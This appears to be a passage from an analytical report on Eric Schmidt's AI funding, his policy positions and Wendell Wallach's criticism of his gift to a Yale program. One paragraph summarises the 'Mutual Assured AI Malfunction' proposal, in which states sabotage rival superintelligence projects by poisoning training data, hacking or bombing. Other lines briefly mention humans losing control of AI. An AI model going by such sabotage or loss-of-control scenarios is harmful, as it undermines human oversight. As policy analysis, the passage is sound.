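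The team's influence on Lamont is also doubtful. He had objected to broad regulation in 2024, before he asked for advice, so the presentation probably gave him evidence for a view he already held. The 2026 law, SB 5, is closer to that view than SB 2 was. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes it as a set of targeted rules rather than a single framework for high-risk AI. But the law also makes employers disclose whether mass layoffs are related to their use of AI, while Sonnenfeld and Henriques had wanted to leave AI's effects on the workforce to the federal government or a group of states. Connecticut still has no sandbox, but the law gives the state's economic development commissioner until January 1, 2028, to recommend how one should work.

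## Eric Schmidt's other AI funding and the objection to the gift

The Yale gift was one of several AI projects that Eric Schmidt led or funded from 2018 onward. Some aim to keep the United States ahead of China, while others fund research on making AI safe and useful. Wendell Wallach, an affiliated scholar at Yale since 2001, argued in February 2022 that the gift would strengthen the technology industry's hold on universities and tie them more closely to the military. Later events largely support his account of what Schmidt wants and owns, but there is much less evidence for his fears about the program itself.

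### Funding for US competitiveness

Schmidt's work on AI policy began in government. In 2016 Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, asked him to serve on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created to advise on AI and security. The commission closed on October 1, 2021. Four days later Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that took on much of the commission's staff.

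SCSP's launch statement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), describes the project's purpose as strengthening "America's long-term global competitiveness." Two former senior Pentagon officials, a former deputy national security advisor and a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee joined Schmidt on the board. The project's model was a study group that Nelson Rockefeller started in 1956, during the Cold War, with Henry Kissinger in charge. Kissinger said in the statement that the country was "at a similar historical moment."

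The Yale gift followed two months later. The two projects cover much the same subject, but SCSP writes recommendations for the government, while a university course can teach students to question those recommendations.

A fellowship sponsored by the Schmidts' Fund for Strategic Innovation at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organization, is closer to the Yale program in design. Yale's program teaches future policymakers about technology, and the fellowship does roughly the reverse by having a technologist study policy. According to the Council's *Technologist-in-Residence Fellowship*, it goes to one person a year, preferably from a private technology company, for ten months of research on technology and foreign policy or national security. The salary for the fellowship that began in September 2024 was $130,000.

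### Funding for safety and general research

The largest published sum is for AI2050, a research program that Schmidt Futures announced in February 2022. The Schmidts committed $125 million over five years, about eight times the Yale gift. Schmidt co-chairs the program with James Manyika, an adviser to Schmidt Futures. Manyika explained its aim by imagining that AI has been hugely beneficial by 2050 and asking which problems people solved to get there.

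Only some of this is safety research. Among the first five fellows, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was working on AI that people can interpret and prove safe. Daniela Rus of MIT was developing brain-inspired algorithms, which is general computer science. The group also included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal philosopher John Tasioulas.

The Schmidts' funding specifically for AI safety is more recent and much smaller. Schmidt Sciences (2025), a nonprofit the couple founded in 2024, reported in July 2025 that its AI safety program had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, an average of roughly $370,000 each. It was also joining a coalition, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that planned to direct up to $20 million to research on safe and aligned AI. That total covers all the members, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and the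 announcement doesn't give Schmidt Sciences' share.

By published sums, the Schmidts have given far more to research than to competitiveness. But SCSP's launch statement includes no budget, and a think tank with about 50 employees probably costs at least several million dollars a year, so the real difference could be considerably smaller.

### Schmidt's public positions

Schmidt wrote about strategic competition with China in a Project Syndicate column in August 2021, before either SCSP or the Yale gift. In April 2023 he opposed a six-month pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China," Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. A month later he wanted the government to leave AI regulation to the industry, according to Hetzner (2023) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*. By December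 2024 he was also warning about the technology itself. Confino (2024) reported his view that someone should be ready to shut down self-improving AI systems in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*.

Schmidt made his most detailed proposal in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued against a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). A congressional commission had proposed such a project the year before. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had also spoken of "a new Manhattan Project" (Nolan, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*).

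They argue that China would have reason to stop the project, because the US could dominate China permanently if it succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if the US lost control of the system. The project would need a huge computing site, which satellites could easily spot. China could begin with spying, then tamper with the training data or hack the cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data center. The US could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep both countries from racing to superintelligence.

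They also rejected a voluntary pause, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger one and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They still wanted the US to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make more of its own chips. So the paper opposes an attempt at monopoly but accepts military and economic rivalry. Nolan's article emphasizes transparency and international cooperation, but the paper's plan relies mainly on the threat of sabotage.

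The plan also depends on each country knowing roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. At an SCSP event in May 2026, the moderator asked Schmidt how deterrence could work when nobody can count a rival's AI the way they can count missiles by satellite. According to the transcript, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), he spent most of his reply on the data needed to train robots and drones. Satellite images can show large data centers but not better algorithms, so a country could misjudge its rival's progress and attack a project that was no threat to it.

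Schmidt still chaired SCSP at the time, according to SCSP (2026). He told the audience that he had worked with the Trump and Biden administrations to restrict China's access to AI chips. He thought the restrictions were losing their effect and that China was only about six months behind. IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the talk, adds that he welcomed a real competitor but disliked China's promotion of open-source AI that the US cannot control. He also wanted the main parties to meet and agree on limits, though he expected them to be tempted to cheat, as members of the oil cartel OPEC are.

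In October 2026 Schmidt said that AI competition is not zero-sum and that China is not America's enemy, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper and had an obvious reason to report this. Its *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) had also covered his appearance at an AI conference in Shanghai as part of a call for cooperation. But Schmidt had also called for agreed limits in front of an American national security audience, so he was probably not just being polite to China. In 2026 he seems to think the US should compete hard while negotiating limits, much as it did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons.

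### Wallach's objection

As a graduate student, Wallach took part in the 1969 strike at Harvard. One of the strikers' main grievances was the university's ties to the military and its suppliers during the Vietnam War. In a Fortune essay published on February 18, 2022, he presented the Yale gift as a step toward a "techno-military-industrial-academic complex."

Wallach accused Schmidt of promoting military AI and a new Cold War with China through the NSCAI's report and *The Age of AI*, the book Schmidt co-wrote with Kissinger. The accusation about military AI is well supported. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) describes drones buzzing over a crowd of technology executives, defense officials and recruits at SCSP's expo in June 2025. In May 2026 Schmidt said the US military should invest much more in automated systems on land, at sea and in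 the air.

Schmidt's main reason was the war in Ukraine, where he had seen drones make tanks and artillery too vulnerable to use. Wallach published his essay six days before Russia's full-scale invasion, so he could not have addressed that argument. Someone who opposes military AI today would have to explain how a country without it could defend itself against one that has it.

It is harder to say whether Schmidt made relations with China worse. He pushed for the chip restrictions, but two administrations that agreed on little else also wanted them, so the rivalry would probably have grown without him. Wallach thought China would rather dominate the world economy than fight a Cold War. Schmidt later came close to this view. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt 2025), he wrote that China was deploying AI "to build the most powerful economy," and worried about the US "winning the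 AI frontier and still losing the AI era."

Wallach also took *The Age of AI* to mean that people should prepare to surrender to the judgments of machines. Schmidt's 2025 paper, however, lists the gradual handover of decisions to AI as one way humans could lose control, and in May 2026 he said he strongly supported human oversight of weapons.

Wallach wrote that Schmidt was seeking defense contracts for Silicon Valley companies in which he had a "vested interest," but named no company or contract. Better evidence came later. In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped write AI laws in Washington without publicly disclosing his investments in AI startups. In March 2025 he became chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company, and in 2026 he told the SCSP audience that he has a company in Ukraine. Fore (2026) reported in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* that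 he also owns about 1 percent of Anthropic. If Anthropic went public at its target value, that stake would be worth $20 billion, about 2,000 times the $10 million in safety grants.

These interests are a good reason to check Schmidt's advice on China and drones against that of people with less to gain, though they don't make him wrong. They matter less for the Yale program unless they affect what it teaches or where it takes students. It is unclear whether the class's California trip included visits to any companies that Schmidt part-owned.

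Wallach's objection to the words "National Power" in the program's name is weaker, because the seminar also covers ethics and safety, and the program took students to Beijing for a dialogue with Chinese students. The name does fit Schmidt's interests, though, and Schmidt Futures listed the program right after SCSP in its account of the couple's giving.

Wallach's broader complaint was that funding from the technology industry determines what universities study. Humanities programs struggle for funds, he wrote, while technology companies and their owners readily pay for research that serves their interests. A donor can have this effect without dictating what is taught. Yale has a program on AI and national power because the Schmidts paid for it, and it might not have raised as much for one on AI and workers' rights, for example. The same is true of most large gifts for a particular subject,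 including AI2050's support for an Oxford philosopher. Wallach's complaint is therefore largely correct, but it also applies to much university funding that few people object to.

A donor who can influence appointments or courses is a more serious problem. Yale had recently faced such a dispute. In September 2021 the historian Beverly Gage announced her resignation as director of the Grand Strategy program, saying that the university had failed to protect the program from donors' pressure. The dispute was over an outside advisory board provided for in the original gift agreement, signed 15 years earlier. The terms of the Schmidt agreement could matter just as much, especially any that give the donors a say in who runs or advises the program.

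Wallach had raised his concerns with Ted Wittenstein in a video call before the essay appeared. By Wallach's account, Wittenstein was proud of the gift and assured him that the program needed critical perspectives to fulfill its goal. Wallach thought this would ensure "a minimum of academic integrity," but added that institutions commonly co-opt critics and push them to the margins.

On the day the essay came out, Wallach spoke at the Yale Cyber Leadership Forum, which the program co-sponsored. This is consistent with Wittenstein's assurance, since the program's director let someone who opposed its funding speak. But Wallach could reply that institutions co-opt critics by giving them a place on a panel. If he could also count not being invited as support for his claim, whether he was invited does little to test it.

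It would be more informative to know whether critics have lasting roles, such as teaching part of the seminar or choosing its speakers. Joan Feigenbaum, who teaches a course with Wittenstein, has such a role, but at the forum she raised doubts about AI's abilities, not about military AI or Schmidt's money.
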